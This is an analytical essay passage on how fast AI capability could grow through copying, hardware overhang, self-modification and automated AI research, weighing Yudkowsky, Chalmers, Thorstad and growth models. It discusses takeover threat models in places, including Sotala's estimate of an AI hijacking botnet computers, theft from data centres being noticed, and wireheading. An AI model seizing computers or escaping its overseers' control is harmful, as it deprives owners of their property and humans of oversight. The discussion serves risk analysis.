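AI Impacts objects that easy copying is not unique to AI. Almost every product takes great effort to develop and much less to reproduce, and all software can be copied without building a factory. If easy copying caused sudden jumps in technology, we would see them everywhere. AI Impacts suggests that we don't because a new program usually replaces one that was only slightly worse and just as widespread. For example, millions of people can install a better audio player, but they already have audio players that are nearly as good.

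AI Impacts accepts that human-level AI would spread quickly and cause a discontinuity if someone developed it while the world's computers were still running much weaker software. But in that case the software itself would already be a discontinuity, and copying would only amplify it. AI Impacts gives a similar answer to the argument that vast numbers of trained systems could appear at once because training a system takes so much more computing than running it. It replies that these systems too would be replacing somewhat worse ones. It was less confident in this answer, and thought it might have missed a stronger form of the argument.

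Unlike an audio player, AI would replace people, not just older software. People can't be copied but AI can, so one might argue that a profession with 10,000 members could suddenly have millions. That argument depends on people doing the whole job until the day AI takes it over. On the gradual path that Garfinkel describes, some of the gain from copying would arrive earlier.

Epoch AI put the number of employees at the leading AI companies at around 10,000 in 2025. Suppose that 10,000 people do all AI research and that the available hardware can run 6.4 million copies of an AI. Suppose also that AI does 90 percent of the tasks, measured by the time they used to take, and does them without delay, while people spend all their time on the rest. Each person can then complete ten times as many projects, and the group matches the output of 100,000 unaided researchers.

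| Share of research tasks that AI can do | Output, in unaided human researchers | Further gain when AI can do everything |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 640-fold |
| 50 percent | 20,000 | 320-fold |
| 90 percent | 100,000 | 64-fold |
| 99 percent | 1,000,000 | 6.4-fold |

The calculation is generous to copying, since it ignores experiments and treats all 6.4 million copies as good researchers. But it suggests that both sides are partly right. The total gain from copying is 640-fold whether automation is sudden or gradual, and AI Impacts' objection does not reduce it. If automation is gradual, though, most of that gain comes before AI can do the entire job. The gains also grow as automation nears completion. Going from 90 to 99 percent of tasks automated multiplies output by ten, while going from zero to 9 percent raises it by only about a tenth. Steady progress in automating tasks could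 therefore sharply accelerate research near the end, even if no program is much better than its predecessor.

AI research also differs from playing music because AI systems can help make their successors, which audio players can't do. The absence of jumps after earlier software releases is therefore good evidence that copying alone doesn't cause discontinuities, but weaker evidence about what copying does when it feeds back into research. The objection seems to succeed against copying as an argument for sudden emergence. It does less to weaken the argument for an explosive aftermath, which depends on how large the gain is and how quickly automation moves through its final stages.

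### Hardware overhang

A hardware overhang would make the gain come faster. According to Sotala, an overhang can arise if hardware improves faster than AI software, so that computers powerful enough to run a digital mind exist for years before anyone knows how to program one.

An AI might even take some of the machines without paying. In 2012, Sotala roughly estimated how many copies an AI could run this way, based on botnets, which are networks of computers that criminals have secretly taken over. He assumed that an AI could hijack as many computers as the best human criminals had, about 350,000, that each would be a hundred times more powerful than a home computer of the time, and that a mind would need 10<sup>13</sup> operations a second. These assumptions allow about 12,000 copies.

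The calculation leaves out the memory that current models need. A model that uses 100 billion weights for each token needs at least 100 gigabytes to store them at one byte each, more than almost any home computer has. If the model were split across several hijacked machines, they would have to exchange data over home internet connections for every token. The computers that matter for an overhang today are therefore mostly in data centres, where owners are more likely to notice a theft.

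The usual answer to the overhang argument is that slightly weaker AIs would have used the same hardware first. If a developer can run a million copies of this year's model, it could presumably have run about as many copies of last year's. The new model then replaces a million slightly worse workers, and earlier models have already used up the overhang by the time the first human-level AI arrives. This is the general argument that weaker systems come before stronger ones, applied to hardware.

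The answer works only if the weaker AI is nearly as useful as the stronger one, which may not be true of long projects. Suppose a project has 20 steps and fails if any step goes wrong. An AI that gets each step right 90 percent of the time completes about 12 percent of its projects, while one that gets each step right 99 percent of the time completes about 82 percent. A moderate improvement in reliability makes the AI nearly seven times as productive, and may make it worth running on hardware that wasn't worth using for its predecessor. A conceptual breakthrough could have a similar effect if earlier systems lacked an essential ability. But people can check the weaker AI's work between steps and correct its mistakes, which makes the difference smaller.

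Current evidence suggests that few AI chips are idle. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. We would expect this if weaker AI systems were using up the overhang as it appeared.

But chips that are already in use can be reassigned. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* notes that a lot of AI computing power lies outside the leading companies, though these companies' share may rise a great deal within a few years. A company with a much better model could outbid some of the other users for computing power. It could also, more quickly, move its own chips from serving customers to research. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 44 percent of its computing power to run models in 2025. If all of the estimated 7 million digital workers had turned to AI research, they would have outnumbered the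 employees of the leading AI companies by about 700 to one. GPT-5 couldn't do most of those employees' work, but a later model might be able to.

Hardware overhang in the original sense, a stock of idle computers, therefore seems a weak reason to expect a hard takeoff. The more plausible risk is that a company very quickly switches busy computers to running a new model for research. The company would lose revenue, and it would gain only the difference between the new model's research and what the old model was already contributing. That difference might be worth the lost revenue if the new model can run research projects on its own and the old one couldn't.

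### What copies share

Each copy of a mind starts with everything the original knew, so unlike a separately trained person, it needs no briefing on the original's projects. Copies also share the same concepts, which Sotala suggests would spare them many of the misunderstandings that arise when two people use one word for different things. If skills can be separated from the rest of a mind, one copy could master a skill and pass it to all the others.

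Copies of a language model need an extra step to share what they learn after training. They all have the same weights, but what one copy discovers during a task stays in its own working text. It can write notes for the others to read, roughly as people do. The developer can also collect signals about what worked and what didn't from many copies, combine them into a single adjustment, and apply it to the shared weights. Epoch AI says that if millions of digital workers could learn from their interactions with the world and share the results, AI systems could accumulate knowledge much faster than people do. Seven million workers would gain about 28,000 years of working experience every day.

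Much of that experience would be repetitive. The random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so a million copies observing the same thing would reduce it only a thousandfold. Pooled learning is more valuable when the copies do different things, particularly when they meet problems that one worker might not see in a lifetime.

Copies might also cooperate better than people do. The economist Mancur Olson showed why large groups of selfish people struggle to achieve even goals they share. Each member's contribution makes a negligible difference, and everyone benefits from success whether or not they helped, so each is tempted to leave the work to others. Sotala argues that minds without self-interest would not have this problem. If they all had the same goal, they would not need contracts or supervisors to make them work for it.

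Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, examined how such cooperation could develop among software copies of human brains. He argued that evolutionary pressures would favour "superorganisms", groups of related copies willing to sacrifice themselves for the group. A copy might accept deletion because others with nearly the same memories would survive. In Sotala's account of the paper, an employer could also save a copy while it was rested and motivated, delete each working copy as it tired, and start again from the saved one. Shulman thought that superorganisms might override human values but could also help solve global coordination problems.

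The argument affects whether one group could outgrow all its rivals, and Hanson doubts that one could. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, on Overcoming Bias, he describes Shulman's paper as an auxiliary argument for the view that a single powerful mind will soon rule the world.

However, copying a mind doesn't by itself give the copies a common goal. Copying a selfish banker produces two selfish bankers who each want the same bank account for themselves. Sotala accepts that copied humans might cooperate no better than people do now, in which case the fall in wages could make copying a disadvantage for them. For the copies to work together, the original must care about some outcome regardless of which copy brings it about. Copies of a language model also receive different instructions from different users, so identical weights don't guarantee that they pursue the same aim. Experiments are needed to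 find out how well actual teams of AI agents cooperate.

### Shared errors and crowds

Copies also share their mistakes. If the original has misunderstood a piece of mathematics, a thousand copies may all approve a faulty proof that relies on it. If *N* judges are equally reliable and the errors of any two have correlation *ρ*, averaging their opinions is only as good as averaging those of *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*) independent judges.

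If their errors have a correlation of 0.1, a million copies are equivalent to just under ten independent judges, and adding more copies can't raise the number above ten. A hundred people whose errors have a correlation of only 0.02 are equivalent to about 34. These correlations are illustrative, but they show how a small, varied group could judge better than an enormous uniform one. The formula applies to combining opinions, not to dividing up work, so a million copies can still test a million different drugs. Shared errors also do less harm where answers can be checked independently, such as by a computer that verifies each step of a proof.

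In the 2013 report, Yudkowsky argued that many brains connected by slow communication achieve much less than a single, correspondingly larger brain would. His evidence was a chess game that Kasparov played over the internet in 1999 against "the World". More than 50,000 people took part and chose each of their moves by voting, with advice from several strong young players. Kasparov won, although he said he had never put so much effort into a game.

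The game is imperfect evidence about copies, since most of Kasparov's opponents were far weaker players than he was. A team of 50,000 Kasparovs would surely have done better than they did, but it might not have done enormously better than one Kasparov. A typical chess position allows about 35 legal moves, so the number of continuations grows about 35-fold with each move by either side. If 50,000 players divided up every continuation, they could look only about three moves further ahead than one player could, counting moves by both sides.

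Some research problems are harder to divide among people than others, and economists account for this by including a penalty for parallel research in their growth models. Copies of an AI can also be compared to large companies and universities, which already combine more thinking than any individual can do. Sotala cites an argument by James Bach that AI would make such organisations more powerful without changing anything fundamental. Sotala replies that human organisations become less efficient as they grow, and that small groups within them often divert them from their original goals. Copies that really shared a goal would avoid the second problem, but they would still have to divide the work and combine the results.

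Developers can make copies less alike by giving them different instructions or by training some of them further on different data. This should make their errors less similar, but the copies also lose some of the shared concepts and skills that made them easy to coordinate. If the errors come from the original training, developers may have to train a second model differently and pay the full cost of training again.

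## Reasoning about self-modification

Copying an AI produces more minds of the same quality, while self-modification, in which an AI changes itself or designs its successor, could produce better ones. Yudkowsky expected more from faster minds than from extra copies, and the most from better-designed minds. One of his reasons was that no number of chimpanzees can match a person's intellectual work.

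### Three kinds of self-modification

An AI could edit its own code or weights, or improve the training of a successor, for example by choosing better data or designing a better learning algorithm. It could also leave the weights alone and improve what researchers call scaffolding, which is the instructions the model receives, the notes it keeps and the programs it can run. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, sorts existing methods by whether they change the model or its scaffolding, and *SIA* (2026) describes a system that changes both.

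| Kind of change | Closest human equivalent | Do people already do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Editing one's own code or weights | Redesigning an adult brain | Hardly at all |
| Improving the training of a successor | Better schools, or children with better-designed brains | Schools yes, brains no |
| Improving the tools around a mind | Writing, computers, universities | Yes, for thousands of years |

In all three cases, gains build on one another only if the AI keeps each change and uses the improved version to look for the next. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) includes this requirement in its definition of recursive self-improvement. For example, a model that corrects a mistake in an essay but doesn't retain how it did so hasn't improved itself.

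Sotala notes that people have improved themselves in a limited way, by inventing technologies and forms of organisation that helped them invent better ones, while the core of the human brain stayed the same. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, similarly observes that no individual has ever experienced runaway self-improvement, but the scientific community has kept improving its methods, and its output has grown roughly exponentially.

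The difference argument is that AI could also do what the first two rows describe. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, calls a way of making minds "extendible" if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent minds. Biological reproduction isn't obviously extendible, since getting better at conceiving children doesn't make the children more intelligent. Machine learning is extendible because a developer who has trained one model can usually improve the algorithm or train for longer.

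### Yudkowsky's argument from evolution

Yudkowsky starts from the premise that natural selection is a poor designer. It has no foresight and spreads improvements slowly. A mutation that makes its carriers 3 percent more successful at reproducing needs about 875 generations to spread through a population of 500,000, and has only a 6 percent chance of doing so at all. Yet this process turned *Australopithecus*, an early hominid with a brain about the size of a chimpanzee's, into *Homo sapiens* within a few million years.

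If each improvement had been much harder than the last, the later stages of human evolution should have taken far longer than the earlier ones, but apparently they didn't. Yudkowsky puts the time from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* at 3.2 million years, and from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* at 1.8 million.

Dates alone can't establish this, because nobody knows how much cleverer hominids became in each interval. Yudkowsky adds evidence from brain size, tools, campfires and the shape of throats, which he thinks suggests steady or slightly accelerating progress. He also argues from the large share of the body's energy that the brain uses. If extra thinking had brought hominids little benefit, their brains should have shrunk as they became more efficient, leaving more energy for muscles or the immune system. Instead, their brains grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's.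 Similarly, when lamps become cheaper to run, people install so many that they spend more on lighting in total.

Natural selection improved hominid brains from outside, whereas a mind that redesigns itself uses each improvement to help find the next. Yudkowsky calls this "folding in" the curve, and claims that such a process either peters out or explodes. He reasons that, without outside help, a mind gets stuck if it isn't clever enough to find significant improvements and accelerates if it is. Few minds would fall in between, and those would be moving towards the point where they accelerate.

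He expects engineers to make progress more easily than natural selection did, because they can picture a whole design before building it. Freely rotating wheels, for example, are very rare in living things because half a wheel is of little use to an animal and selection can't plan ahead.

### Whether a mind must stall or accelerate

Suppose a mind's capability depends on the total effort that has gone into its design, and that once the mind takes over the work, the effort it adds each year is proportional to its capability. How its capability then grows depends heavily on the shape of the curve relating capability to total effort.

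| How capability responds to total effort | Growth under steady outside effort | Growth when the mind supplies the effort |
|---|---|---|
| Rises by one unit when effort increases tenfold | Slows sharply | Still slows |
| Doubles when effort quadruples | Slows | Stays steady, with the same gain every year |
| Doubles when effort doubles | Stays steady | Exponential, doubling at regular intervals |
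| Quadruples when effort doubles | Speeds up | Becomes infinite within a finite time |

In the second row, the mind keeps improving forever without stalling or exploding. The third row is closest to Yudkowsky's reading of the fossils. He thinks progress may have accelerated a little, but that selection for intelligence probably also intensified as competition among hominids came to depend more on brains. This stronger selection could explain the acceleration even if returns were only proportional. Proportional returns would give exponential growth, which can be fast or slow, as one of his readers objected in 2008, and we can't tell which from the fossils.

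The claim that weaker minds get stuck depends on a further assumption, that a mind below some threshold can find almost no improvements. Early AI research gives this assumption some support. Douglas Lenat's programs AM and Eurisko came closest to the open-ended learning that researchers wanted. They made promising discoveries but then, as Hall recounts, "ran out of steam". So many self-improving programs failed this way that critics called the whole idea the bootstrap fallacy.

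But companies employ thousands of people to improve AI systems, so an AI that would get stuck improving itself alone can still contribute a tenth of the work, and its successor a fifth. Research then shifts gradually from people to AI rather than at a sharp threshold, as on Garfinkel's path to human-level AI.

Hall expected a slower takeoff for a different reason. He thought that unlimited self-improvement would require a community of AIs at the level of research scientists, because individuals become inflexible and science often needs a maverick to overturn the accepted view. Copying weakens this argument, since a company with enough hardware could create the community soon after building its first member. The argument still has some force, because identical copies may share a blind spot and are unlikely to challenge a view the others accept.

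### What hominid evolution can show

AI Impacts discusses a related argument, that humans became vastly more successful than other hominids in a short time, so AI might make a similar jump. It replies that natural selection favoured animals that could prosper physically and socially in the short term, not those with the talents humans now excel at, such as quantum physics. Judged by short-term success, it isn't clear that humans improved on earlier hominids by an unusual amount. Someone who had bred apes for scientific ability might have produced chimp-sized brains that did science somewhat worse than people do, with no sudden jump at the end.

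This reply also weakens Yudkowsky's argument, though in a different place. Estimating returns requires knowing both how much effort went in and how much ability came out. If scientific ability was a by-product of selection for something else, the length of time between two fossils is weak evidence of the effort that went into it. But the reply also partly supports Yudkowsky, because if an undirected process produced scientists by accident, a designer trying to produce them might do much better. That is a reason to expect large gains above the human level, but it doesn't show how quickly they become harder to find.

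Humans also far outnumber chimpanzees and can pass on what they learn. Perhaps we reached the Moon mainly because language let people accumulate knowledge, in which case much of the human advantage was a one-time gain. Yudkowsky answers that chimpanzees who could transfer skills directly between their brains would probably still never understand linear algebra. This seems right, but it shows only that individual intelligence was necessary, not how much of the human advantage it explains.

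According to Hall, Neanderthals' brains were about 10 percent larger than ours, yet their technology stayed almost unchanged for 100,000 years. Hall infers that *Homo sapiens* had a general ability to learn that Neanderthals lacked. But it could equally be that Neanderthals lived in groups too small or isolated to accumulate inventions. AI Impacts says it would take the evolutionary argument more seriously if research showed that individual humans are radically better than apes at particular mental tasks, and that this ability explains our success better than sharing innovations does.

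Human evolution could also have been a fluke, since planets where intelligence never evolved have no one to observe them. Yudkowsky answers this worry using work by Hanson, Shulman and Bostrom. If many burglars each have five hours to open five locks, and every lock takes at least ten hours on average, the few who succeed will have spent roughly equal time on each lock, however much the locks differ in difficulty. Similarly, if intelligence required several very improbable steps, those steps should be spread across billions of years on the planets where it evolved. The last few million years are too short to be one of those steps, so luck probably doesn't explain the final stage.

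Hominids became much more intelligent without needing brains a hundred times larger, which counts against any theory on which each small gain in intelligence requires an enormous increase in hardware. It therefore also counts against the view that self-improvement must stall immediately, but it isn't enough to choose between the middle rows of the table.

### Chalmers's proportionality thesis

The philosopher David Chalmers states the assumption about future minds more precisely. His proportionality thesis is that increases in intelligence always lead to at least proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Let *G*(*a*) be the intelligence of a designer *a*, and *G*′(*a*) the intelligence of the best system *a* can create. The thesis is that if *b* is more intelligent than *a*, then *G*′(*b*)/*G*′(*a*) is at least *G*(*b*)/*G*(*a*).

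If people can build a machine 10 percent more intelligent than themselves, that machine can then build one at least 10 percent more intelligent than itself, and so on. After 49 generations, the result is more than a hundred times as intelligent as a person, if we can put a number on intelligence at all. But if the gain halves each time, from 10 percent to 5 to 2.5, the total never gets more than about 21 percent above the starting point. The first gain is 10 percent in both cases, so we can't tell them apart from the first generation alone.

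Chalmers offers several ways to weaken the thesis to make it easier to defend. It need only hold for some kinds of AI, and for enough generations to reach superintelligence. It could also concern an ability other than intelligence, as long as having more of that ability helps a system create successors with even more of it. Programming ability is a plausible candidate, but we would then need a separate reason to think that other abilities, such as planning or persuasion, improve along with it. Chalmers regards this as an open question.

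The argument also depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. Chalmers points out that if it works for one measure, it will almost certainly fail for another, such as the logarithm of the first. A score that rises 10% each generation grows exponentially on the original scale and linearly on the logarithmic one. Since the shape of the growth depends on the scale, the disagreement has to be about what the later systems can do.

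The thesis also sets no timescale. 49 generations would take seven weeks at one a day, or about half a century at one a year. Chalmers argues for speed with a separate premise, that the machines will run on hardware much faster than brains. Even then, he predicts superintelligence only "within decades", which he calls conservative. Someone could therefore accept the whole argument and still reject a hard takeoff. Chalmers also thinks the most likely obstacle is motivation, because people may decide not to build such systems, or the systems may see that creating a more intelligent successor isn't in their interests.

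### Thorstad's objections

*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2024) criticises both the proportionality thesis and the evidence for it. Chalmers's main evidence is that a relatively small difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person let Turing help to invent the computer, while the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad objects that this is a single observation from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that proportionality would hold over dozens of generations.

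Thorstad adds that the comparison confuses intelligence with skill at design, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent but couldn't have done Turing's work. If Chalmers restated the thesis in terms of design skill alone, we would have no reason to call the gap between Turing and an average person small, and it isn't obvious that Turing's machines could design anything. These criticisms seem correct and leave the thesis with very little direct support, although they don't show that it is false.

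The most damaging objection to the thesis itself is that good ideas become harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish to catch are caught first. In the 1950s, each billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty new drugs approved in the United States, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. Thorstad argues that this difficulty comes from the problems, not from the people working on them, so AI researchers will face it too.

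If that is right, the thesis is probably false as a claim about what "always" happens. Chalmers's weaker versions might survive, because drug researchers in the 2000s had the same kind of brains as those in the 1950s, while self-improving researchers would have different minds from their predecessors. Growth models give the numerical condition under which rising ability outweighs rising difficulty, but we can't learn from drug discovery whether AI research would meet it.

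Thorstad also cites evidence that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear improvements in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. This is a good reply to anyone who expects intelligence to grow in step with transistor counts, which rose 33-millionfold between 1972 and 2022. It is weaker against Chalmers, partly because whether an improvement looks linear depends on the scale used to measure it. Chess ratings are logarithmic, with each extra 400 points multiplying a player's odds by about ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Better algorithms can also provide gains that hardware does not. Sotala mentions a production-planning benchmark on which performance improved about 43-million-fold between 1988 and 2003, with a factor of roughly 1,000 coming from better hardware and roughly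 43,000 from better algorithms.

Bottlenecks and physical constraints mainly affect how fast a self-improvement loop could run and where it would end. Thorstad's point about bottlenecks is Amdahl's law applied to the components of an algorithm. He also notes that new chip factories cost billions of dollars. Yudkowsky's answer is that an AI, unlike a pile of uranium, would look for ways around whatever was slowing it down and would choose the improvements that helped soonest. If an AI could improve itself by 0.1 percent every hour for a year, the gains would compound to more than 6,000-fold. That rate would be hard to sustain, because small improvements to the same program tend to run out.

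Thorstad argues that sustained explosive growth is an extraordinary hypothesis and so needs extraordinary evidence. It is fair to ask this of people who predict machines as far above us as we are above mice. But a hard takeoff requires only that AI gets beyond human control, which might take much less growth. AI Impacts makes a similar point that doesn't depend on how extraordinary the claim is. Positive feedback loops are common, but very few become fast and persistent enough to dominate the world, so we need a specific reason to think this one would.

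### Editing without understanding

Sotala says that a mind must understand its own architecture well enough to know which changes are sensible. An AI would not necessarily find this easy. Programmers can edit software because people wrote it in languages designed for human readers and in parts that each do a known job. A trained neural network's weights have no labels. A computer can change any of them in an instant, but nobody can generally say which ones to change to make the model better at planning experiments. In this respect, a large network may be more like a brain than a spreadsheet program.

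Sotala describes a disagreement over whether general intelligence follows from a compact theory, like relativity, or consists of many separate tricks. If it consists of tricks, an AI would have to improve them one at a time. He also cites Richard Loosemore's argument that a mind's behaviour might be impossible to derive from the rules its parts follow. If so, designers would have to try many similar architectures to see which worked.

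A mind can be improved without anyone understanding how it works, however. Natural selection improved brains this way. Training improves a neural network by adjusting each weight in whichever direction reduces the network's errors, and the developer needn't know what any weight does. Digital minds have a large advantage over people in this kind of search because they can be copied and brains can't. An AI could modify thousands of copies of itself in different ways, test them all, and delete the ones that got worse. Poor understanding therefore means that self-modification takes more trial and error, but doesn't rule it out.

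An AI can adjust an existing model with fairly little compute, but a new architecture usually has to be trained from scratch. If each generation needs a 90-day training run and improves the system's ability by 10 percent, a hundredfold gain takes 49 generations, or about twelve years. If each generation doubles the system's ability instead, the same gain takes seven generations, or less than two years. The AI could test its ideas on small models first. If each test used a thousandth of the compute of a full run, it could run a thousand tests with the compute for one full run, though some ideas that work in small models fail in large ones.

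Scaffolding is the easiest part of an AI system to change, because much of it is ordinary code and written instructions, which an AI can read and rewrite within minutes. This makes changing scaffolding the fastest self-improvement loop, though it may also be the most limited. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) argues that a model's fixed weights plausibly set an ultimate ceiling on what better scaffolding can achieve. But it also warns against treating fixed weights as evidence that a system will soon level off, since new tools can keep expanding what the same model can do. People, for example, went from stone axes to spacecraft with much the same brains.

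### Finding out whether a change helped

An AI that modifies itself also has to find out whether it has improved. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) notes that when a system produces its own training data or rewards, their quality limits how much it can improve. An AI with poor taste that marks its own essays will learn to write essays that suit that taste. Sotala describes an extreme case called wireheading, in which a mind alters itself so that it seems to be achieving its goals when it isn't. Afterwards it may not want to repair the damage.

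An AI can get reliable feedback quickly when a computer can check the answers, as in much of programming. Other abilities take longer to test. Judging whether a new version chooses better research projects may require waiting months, or years in medicine, to see how the projects turn out.

Small improvements are also hard to detect. Suppose the old version succeeds at half of its tasks and the new one at 51 percent. By the usual statistical standards, reliably detecting that difference takes about 39,000 separate tasks for each version. If the new version succeeded at 60 percent, it would take fewer than 400. Thousands of copies can attempt the tasks at the same time, but the comparison still takes at least as long as a single task. If a task involves growing cells for a month, the comparison takes at least a month.

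This objection is weaker for AI research than for most sciences, because AI experiments run on computers. Yudkowsky's version of a takeoff begins with an AI doing better computer science than its inventors, on hardware it already has or can rent, which avoids most of the slow contact with the outside world. Because feedback is uneven, the AI would probably improve much faster at programming and mathematics than at skills that only slow experience can test. The link that Chalmers needs between programming and other abilities would therefore be weakest where feedback is slowest.

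The arguments give good reason to think a feedback loop is possible, since people already run a slow one with tools and institutions, and AI could add better-designed minds to it. But they don't establish how strong the loop would be. A 10 percent gain every three months and a doubling every week are both consistent with everything Yudkowsky and Chalmers say about self-improvement, but only the second would leave people almost no time to respond. To tell them apart, researchers would have to measure how much each round of improvement adds, how long it takes, and how quickly the gains shrink as the easy ones run out.

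## Growth models with AI researchers in them

Growth models combine the size, duration and diminishing returns of successive improvements in a single calculation. Economists developed them to explain how research raises output. Several economists have now adapted them to the case where AI does the research that improves AI.

### The 36-month series

In the simplest model, Yudkowsky's naive extrapolation from Moore's law, the AI researchers run on the computers they improve. Each doubling of speed therefore takes half as long as the last (18 months, then 9, then 4.5), and speed becomes infinite after 36 months. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) describes a version by Solomonoff in which the first doubling takes two years and speed becomes infinite after four.

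Nobody should take the ending literally, and Ord doubts that anyone in the field does. The eleventh doubling would require designing a new generation of chips and building the equipment to make them in about 13 hours. Sustaining Moore's law has also taken more and more researchers and money, and physics limits how fast a chip can run.

The series also assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of thinking. If each took twice as much thinking as the last, the researchers' extra speed would offset this, and every doubling would take 18 months. The outcome therefore depends on how quickly the work gets harder compared with how quickly the researchers speed up.

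The total time can be finite even if speed doesn't double every generation. Ord describes a result by the roboticist Hans Moravec. If the *n*th generation of machines is *n*² times as fast as the first, the steps take 18, 4.5, 2, 1.1, ... months, which add up to just under 30 months. If the *n*th generation is only *n* times as fast, the steps take 18, 9, 6, 4.5, ... months, and the total grows without limit.

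### The research equation

Economists usually represent rising difficulty with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995. Applied to AI software, it is:

growth rate of *A* = *d* × *L*<sup>*a*</sup> × *A*<sup>−*b*</sup>

Here *A* is software efficiency, meaning how much useful work AI can do on a given amount of hardware. *L* is the number of researchers, and *d* is a constant that sets the overall pace.

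The exponent *a* measures the penalty for working in parallel. If *a* is 1, there is no penalty, and doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate. If *a* is 0.5, doubling the growth rate takes four times as many researchers, because some of them duplicate each other's work or get in each other's way. The exponent *b* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If *b* is 0.5, the same number of researchers produces half the growth rate once *A* has quadrupled.

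With a fixed number of researchers, growth keeps slowing. It stays steady only if *L*<sup>*a*</sup> rises as fast as *A*<sup>*b*</sup>, so that *A* doubles *a*/*b* times for every doubling of research input. This ratio is *r*, the returns to research.

Now suppose that AI does all the research. On fixed hardware, doubling software efficiency lets a company run twice as many AI researchers of the same ability. The number of researchers is then proportional to *A*, so we can replace *L* with *cA*, where *c* is a constant:

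growth rate of *A* = *d* × *c*<sup>*a*</sup> × *A*<sup>*a* − *b*</sup>

If *a* is greater than *b*, the exponent is positive and growth speeds up as *A* rises. This is the same as saying that *r* is greater than 1. If *r* is exactly 1, growth stays steady, and if it is less than 1, growth slows even though AI is doing all the work. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, derive the same condition. (Ord uses *r* for a different quantity, 1 + *a* − *b*, but the threshold is still 1.)

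Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that diminishing returns or bottlenecks could stop Good's intelligence explosion even after AI has automated AI research.

### Five doublings on either side of the threshold

Each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by 2<sup>*a* − *b*</sup>, so the next doubling takes 2<sup>*b* − *a*</sup> times as long. If *a* is 0.6 and *b* is 0.5, *r* is 1.2 and each doubling takes about 93 percent as long as the one before. If *a* is 0.4, with the same *b*, *r* is 0.8 and each doubling takes about 7 percent longer than the one before. In the table, the first doubling in both cases takes 4.5 months, which is the time Chan and colleagues use for how long better software currently takes to double training efficiency.

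| Doubling | Months it takes if *r* = 1.2 | Months it takes if *r* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| 3 | 3.9 | 5.2 |
| 4 | 3.7 | 5.5 |
| 5 | 3.4 | 5.9 |
| Total | 19.7 | 26.0 |

Efficiency becomes infinite after about five and a half years with *r* at 1.2, but never does with *r* at 0.8. Yet the two cases complete their first five doublings, a 32-fold improvement, only about six months apart. Someone watching the early stages would find it hard to tell which case they were in, especially if the measurements were noisy.

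Neither case looks much like a hard takeoff. If *r* exceeds 1, growth will accelerate, but not necessarily quickly. The rate of acceleration depends on the difference between *a* and *b*, which can be large or small for the same ratio.

Chan and colleagues, for example, average estimates from three areas of AI research and get 1.40 for *a* and 1.01 for *b*, so *r* is about 1.4. Each doubling would then take 76 percent as long as the last, and progress would be ten times faster after about 17 months.

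A value of *a* above 1 is odd, though, because it would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, the opposite of a penalty for working in parallel. If we keep *r* the same but lower *a* to 1, the tenfold acceleration takes about 23 months. If *a* is 0.6, it takes about 37 months.

### More researchers or faster ones

All of these calculations start from today's pace, so they leave out the jump in the number of researchers when AI takes over research. Copying AI researchers increases *L*, and a hundred times as many researchers multiply the growth rate by 100<sup>*a*</sup>, which is 10 if *a* is 0.5.

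The jump could matter more than *r*. Suppose 6.4 million AI copies replace 10,000 human researchers, a 640-fold increase. If *a* is 0.4, the growth rate rises about 13-fold, and the five doublings in the right-hand column take two months instead of 26. If *a* is 0.6, the growth rate rises about 48-fold, and the five doublings in the left-hand column take 12 days. So progress could be very fast for a while even if *r* is below 1, although it would slow as ideas got harder to find.

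These figures rely on the same assumptions that favor copying as the original estimate of 640. If AI takes over gradually, much of the acceleration happens earlier and over a longer period.

Making researchers 100 times faster would raise growth more than having 100 times as many of them. If researchers and everything they wait for ran 100 times faster, the whole field would make the same discoveries in the same order in a hundredth of the time. The growth rate would rise 100-fold, whatever the value of *a*. In practice, some experiments would not speed up as much, which would reduce the gain, as Amdahl's law describes.

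The difference also affects the threshold. The derivation above assumed that a company uses better software to run more copies. If it could instead use all the improvement to speed up a fixed number of copies, the growth rate would be proportional to *A*<sup>1 − *b*</sup>, and growth would accelerate whenever *b* was less than 1. In the example where *r* is 0.8, *b* is 0.5, so each doubling would take 29 percent less time than the last instead of 7 percent more. This somewhat supports Yudkowsky's view that faster minds matter more than extra ones. But developers can't turn all their efficiency gains into speed, because a language model has to produce its tokens one after another.

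The equation may also overestimate how much very large numbers of researchers would speed up progress. If *a* is 0.5, a million times as many researchers make progress a thousand times faster, and adding more would keep speeding it up without limit. The economist Phil Trammell argues in Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that there may be a limit, set by how well people or AIs can divide up the work, coordinate it and combine the results. Chan and colleagues add that economists have tested these equations against growth rates of a few percent a year, far below the rates in an intelligence explosion.

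The equation captures self-modification least well. *A* measures how many researchers of a given ability the hardware can run, so Ord calls the result a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion. He sees the model as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making themselves more intelligent, and would presumably do so when that helped more than raising *A*.

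*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli 2026) illustrates the problem using the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The standard equation implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford. If this is wrong, a gain in an AI's ability can be worth more than any number of extra copies of it, and estimates of *r* that count only efficiency are too low.

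### Computing power for experiments

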